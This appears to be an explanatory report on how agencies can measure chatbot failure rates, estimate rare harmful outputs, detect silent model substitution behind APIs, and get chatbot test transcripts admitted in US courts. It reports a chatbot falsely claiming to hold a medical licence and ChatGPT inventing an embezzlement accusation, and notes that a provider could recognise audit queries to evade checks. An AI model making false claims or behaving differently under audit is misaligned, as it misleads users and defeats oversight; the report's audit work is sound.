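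Stopping at the first failure also distorts the measured rate. Suppose a product fails 1 per cent of the time, and many testers each run it until they see a failure, then divide one by the number of runs. On average, they will report a rate of nearly 5 per cent, because those who see a failure early report very high rates, and the lower rates from the others don't offset them. An agency should therefore fix the number of runs before it starts.

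Companies can select results too, by reporting only the best of several tests. A product that is 95 per cent accurate will probably score about 97 per cent on the best of ten tests with 200 fresh questions each. Comparing many products also makes it more likely that some of the gaps between them are due to luck. When *evalci* re-analysed a public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

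*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the first few results to choose which prompts to run again, so that a limited budget uncovers more of the failures that a short test missed. An agency could sensibly use this method to find out whether a fault exists. But the share of runs that fail will be higher than the product's true failure rate, because the method favours the prompts most likely to fail.

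### Estimating failures too rare to count

According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), simply repeating a test is not a feasible way to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Researchers have been looking for ways to estimate such rates with far fewer runs.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and weight each one to correct for the alteration. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from the real model and a 1 in 10 chance of coming from the altered one. In 500 runs, the altered model would produce it about 50 times. Each of those counts as a thousandth of a failure, because the answer is a thousand times less likely in the real model. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 runs, or 1 in 10,000, which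 matches the real model's rate. Five hundred runs of the real model would probably have produced no failures.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary runs but took 10 to 20 times fewer runs. The team also estimated how often two of the models hallucinated, but on only 20 leading questions. The method depends on the altered model making the same mistakes as the real one, and on a grader that can recognise them. The tests covered small models answering single questions, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a long conversation with ChatGPT.

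The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does not alter the model. It uses the model's internal activity to identify unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and allocates more runs to them. The method of Angell and colleagues needs the model's weights. The European Commission can request access to both the internal activity and the weights under the AI Act, but an investigator with an ordinary account has access to neither, so cannot use these methods.

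A third approach is to forecast the highest risk in a large set of questions from a smaller set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then uses the ten riskiest to make the forecast. When the paper used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to help an agency decide whether to demand a company's logs, but not to settle whether a rate is above or below 1 in 100,000, because the true rate behind a forecast of 1 in 50,000 could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500,000.

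### Test prompts and real users

Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. An agency that wants to say how often a product harms its users has to show that its test questions do.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As Executive Gov explains it, benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the broader population of similar questions. After running the 50 prompts 20 times each, the agency could estimate the failure rate on those exact prompts at 6 per cent, give or take about one percentage point. For similar prompts that it had not written, the rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 per cent.

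Neither range describes the failure rate among users unless they ask each kind of question in the same proportions as the test. Suppose half of an agency's health prompts concern emergencies, where the chatbot fails 10 per cent of the time, and half concern routine matters, where it fails 2 per cent of the time. The failure rate in the test is 6 per cent. If only one in 20 real health questions concerns an emergency, the rate among users is 2.4 per cent (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2). The agency needs the company's logs, or a good survey, to learn the real proportions. The Dutch authority would have had to reweight the results from its simulated voters in the same way to estimate a rate for real users.

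A low rate per answer can still affect many people. If 1 per cent of a chatbot's answers are dangerous and the failures are independent, someone who asks 100 questions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. The failures will probably cluster among certain users, so fewer people will be affected, but some of them will get many dangerous answers. An agency should therefore specify whether its rate refers to answers, conversations or people.

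*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that a legal AI benchmark is informative about a real case only if the task, its size and the type of documents fall within the range the benchmark covers. Similar doubts apply to medical summaries. If Pieces had measured its rate mostly on patients who stayed two nights, a hospital could not assume the same rate for someone who had spent six weeks in intensive care, because the record would be far longer and there would be more chances for error.

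## Test results as evidence in court

An agency's test results help it in a lawsuit only if the judge admits them as evidence. No US court is known to have ruled on whether an agency's transcript of its own test conversation with a chatbot is admissible. The existing rules give a fairly clear idea of how a court would treat such a transcript, including the one of the Pennsylvania investigator's conversation with "Emilie". His case is in a state court, but Pennsylvania's rules of evidence largely follow the federal ones.

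### Showing that the transcript is genuine

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Lawyers call this authentication, and the standard is low. An investigator who recorded a conversation with the AI product could meet it by testifying that he had the conversation and that the recording matches what he saw.

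Rule 901 also allows evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examined 19 federal opinions, issued between January 2020 and April 2026, that discussed this route. The party offering the evidence had used it in only two of them, while 13 mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge. The route would also be awkward for Pennsylvania, because the state claims only that its investigator recorded Character.AI's answers accurately, not that the answers themselves are accurate.

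Rule 902 lets a written certificate replace live testimony for some electronic records and copies. A certificate for a copy usually relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If the investigator computed the hash on the day he made the recording, the state could show that nobody had edited the recording since. But the certificate has to be specific. The same essay describes a federal court in New York that would not approve spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance, because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information.

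A company could claim that a test transcript is fake, since anyone can change the text in a browser window before taking a screenshot. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

The committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, chaired by Furman, is keeping a deepfake rule in reserve. Under the rule described in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the challenger would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Courts can already reject vaguer attacks. Furman cites a 2019 appeals decision that upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked. Character Technologies would also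 have to explain what its own log of the chat contained.

### Hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. The hearsay rule does not exclude the chatbot Emilie's claim that it held a licence, because Pennsylvania would offer the claim to prove that the chatbot made it, and the state's case is that the claim is false. The state would offer the investigator's messages about feeling sad as context for the chatbot's answers, not as proof that he was depressed.

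A second answer to a hearsay objection is that only a person can make a "statement" under the rule. In *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, a 2025 federal case in Tennessee, an insurer relied on a wind report generated from storm models, AI and radar data. The court rejected the hearsay objection because machine-generated data is not a statement, according to internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* Furman's committee also thinks the rule probably does not apply to AI output. internetcases cautions that the argument is weaker when the output only reorganises what a person typed in.

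Hearsay is a bigger problem for written accounts of a test. If the state offered the investigator's written report instead of his testimony, the report would be hearsay. The federal rules make an exception in civil cases for factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. That exception does not cover a campaign group's study, so Florida could not simply give jurors the Center for Countering Digital Hate's report as proof of ChatGPT's failure rate. It would probably have to call the testers, or an expert who could reasonably rely on such studies.

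A court may also reject an agency's evidence if the agency has run it through another AI tool. In September 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Tampa rejected a translated text message because the translator had relied on AI and also sent the original message, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2026).

### When the agency needs an expert

An ordinary witness can describe what a screen showed. If the state wanted to prove that Emilie claims a licence in 30 per cent of conversations, it would need an expert, because that figure depends on how the testers sampled and scored the answers. Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

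Experts who use AI have had mixed results in court. In a 2024 New York Surrogate's Court case, *In re Weber*, a trustee was accused of mishandling a family trust, and one expert used Microsoft's Copilot to help calculate the losses. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* recounts that he could not recall his prompt or say which sources Copilot had relied on. The judge then asked Copilot on three court computers what a $250,000 investment would have grown to by 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The judge threw out the expert's calculation.

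A federal court in New York allowed testimony from an expert who had used ChatGPT only to "confirm what he had already opined", according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. An agency that uses a language model to grade test answers is closer to the expert in *Weber*, unless people have checked a sample of the grades and measured how often they are wrong.

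A proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same opinion from a person would count as expert testimony. An AI grader's scores would have to meet those standards even if an official submitted only a printout. The rule should not affect Emilie's answers, because the state does not rely on Emilie's opinions.

The proposed Rule 707 has stalled. The committee published a first version in August 2025, rewrote it in May 2026 after mixed comments, and decided not to publish the new version yet. The rule is not among the proposals open for comment since August, which are listed in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested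 Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee revives the rule, it could not take effect before December 2029.

### When nobody can reproduce the answer

A company may tell the court that it typed the same words and got a harmless answer. *Weber* shows why this does not discredit the agency's recording. An investment has only one value on a given date, so the judge had good reason to distrust Copilot as a calculator when it gave different answers on three computers. But the second computer's answer was no reason to doubt what the first one had displayed.

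Failed attempts to reproduce a behaviour are evidence against some allegations. If Pennsylvania alleged that Emilie always claims to hold a licence, 50 chats without that claim would suggest that the allegation was wrong or that the product had changed. The same chats would be much weaker evidence against an allegation that Emilie had made the claim once.

An agency that has recorded a chatbot claiming to hold a licence can support the recording by repeating the conversation. It could do this 200 times, for example, and report how often the chatbot made the claim, even in different words. The company's log of the original conversation would be better evidence, because it would show whether the chatbot gave that particular answer.

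An admission can also establish what a product said, as in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Mark Walters, a spokesman for a gun-rights group, sued in Georgia because ChatGPT had told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) includes the heading "ChatGPT Provided Riehl With Obviously Erroneous Information", so nobody needed to reproduce the answer.

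The court still ruled for OpenAI, holding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* recounts that Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The decision is a poor guide to how a frightened patient would read a chatbot's answer, but it suggests that a company may do better by relying on its disclaimers than by disputing the transcript.

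### When the product no longer exists

A case can easily take two years to reach trial, and by then the company may have retired the model the agency tested. A good recording of the test can still prove the violation, but an order about future conduct is harder to get, because the company will say there is nothing left to prohibit.

US courts are wary of that argument. A company that stops voluntarily normally has to show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to start again, which is difficult if the company can change a chatbot's instructions overnight. But the law that lets the FTC go straight to federal court for an injunction applies to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that this did not cover conduct that had ended about five years earlier. The FTC can still pursue past violations in its own administrative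 proceedings.

The agency therefore needs to know whether the current product is the one it tested. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that regulators assess a model once and then assume that the API keeps serving the same model. Researchers have developed statistical tests of that assumption.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider is secretly answering some requests with a different model. The auditor sends requests through the API, then uses local computers to score how likely the promised model would be to write each answer. If another model wrote some of them, too many answers will be unlikely. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings and software, which changes the probabilities. The test therefore adjusts for temperature, counts the remaining unlikely answers, and compares the count with results from a range of legitimate set-ups.

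The test stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 ordinary honest services it checked, which covered two model families. It could detect a 10 per cent substitution rate with a few hundred requests, costing cents in API charges.

An agency could not use this method on ChatGPT without the model's weights, which OpenAI keeps private. It would have to compare the product's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does this by comparing two visits to the same API, starting from the assumption that the model has not changed between them. *Log Probability Tracking* compares the probabilities that an API reports for the next piece of text. These vary a little even when the model stays the same, so the method needs a statistical test to separate a real change from noise. Only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through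 OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned these probabilities.

Agencies have to take the first set of measurements before the model changes, because they cannot collect it afterwards. The tests examine an API, so they can miss a new filter in the app. They also do not show why a model changed or whether the change made it safer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual audit questions and send them to the model it had promised.

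Only the company can keep the old version of a product, so an agency should send a preservation demand as soon as it has a suspicious transcript. The demand should cover the weights, system prompt, filters, settings and supporting software as well as the logs, because the model alone would not behave like the product customers used. An expert could then use this material to run the old version again and measure how often it failed, even if it never repeated the original answer.

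A company's duty to preserve evidence generally begins when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a written demand makes that date hard to dispute. But under the federal rules of civil procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. Such intent is hard to prove if the company routinely retires old models.

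### What to record

| Item | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|
| Account, plan and chat history | Earlier chats can change the answer, and the account name helps to find the company's log. |
| Date, time and time zone | These connect the run to a log entry and to the version in use. |
| Version shown on screen | The company may change the model without changing its name, so the agency should check the name against company records. |
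| Settings | Web search, memory or a special mode may have caused the answer. |
| Full conversation | The court can see whether the tester led the chatbot, and the company can demand any missing parts. |
| Every run, including failures | Without the harmless answers, nobody can calculate a rate. |
| Scoring rule, dated before the first run | The agency cannot then redefine failure to suit the answers. |

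An agency may want to withhold its failed test runs from the company as its lawyers' work product, which the other side usually cannot demand. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York held that this protection did not cover documents a criminal defendant had prepared with generative AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Is Not Your Lawyer*. An agency whose lawyers directed the testing has a stronger argument, but the company could probably find the runs in its own logs. If the agency's expert considered the runs in forming an opinion, the agency would normally have to disclose them anyway.

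### How much proof each stage needs

An agency needs little evidence to open an investigation. The US Supreme Court held in 1950 that an agency may investigate on suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law. A single screenshot is enough, and the agency can use it to justify a demand for logs.

An interim order requires more. To get a preliminary injunction, the FTC has to convince a court that the order is in the public interest, considering how likely the agency is to win and how the order would affect each side. Judges often accept hearsay and incomplete evidence at this stage because they have to decide quickly. Pennsylvania's courts also treat a continuing breach of a statute as irreparable harm, so the state would not have to find an injured patient. The Emilie recording might therefore be enough for an order about Emilie, if the judge agrees that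 the company "held forth" as a doctor. In the Dutch case against Grok, well-founded doubt about the safeguards was enough for an interim order.

A settlement has no fixed standard of proof. A company may settle because a trial would cost more than the penalty, so the Workado and Pieces settlements are weak evidence of how either case would have gone in court.

At trial, a civil claim normally has to be more likely true than not, which is a different standard from the 95 per cent confidence that statisticians often require. A result that narrowly misses the statistical threshold can still help an agency that also has internal documents and customer complaints. Florida's separate investigation of OpenAI could lead to a criminal charge, which would require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

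### Terms of service that restrict testing

AI companies' terms often restrict automated use, and some forbid false identities. Breaching these terms does not in itself keep test results out of court, because the Federal Rules of Evidence admit relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another federal rule excludes it.

The terms probably do not bind a federal agency either, because an employee with no authority to sign contracts generally cannot commit the government by clicking "I agree". The federal computer-hacking law also exempts lawfully authorised investigations by law-enforcement agencies, although it is less clear whether a state licensing board counts as such an agency. The more practical risk is that the company closes the investigator's account.

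Outside researchers face more legal risk because they accept the terms of service for themselves. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington concluded that academics who planned to create fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination would not commit a crime under the hacking law merely by breaching the sites' terms. A company can still sue for breach of contract, as X did in 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly over how the group had collected posts. A judge dismissed the case the next year, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

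A 2016 federal law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act, voids standard contract terms that stop customers from publishing reviews or "performance assessments". It protects publishing test results more clearly than using a program to collect thousands of answers. An agency that wants to rely on an outside study could ask the researchers for their script and run it from its own accounts. The agency would then also have a witness who could testify about the results.
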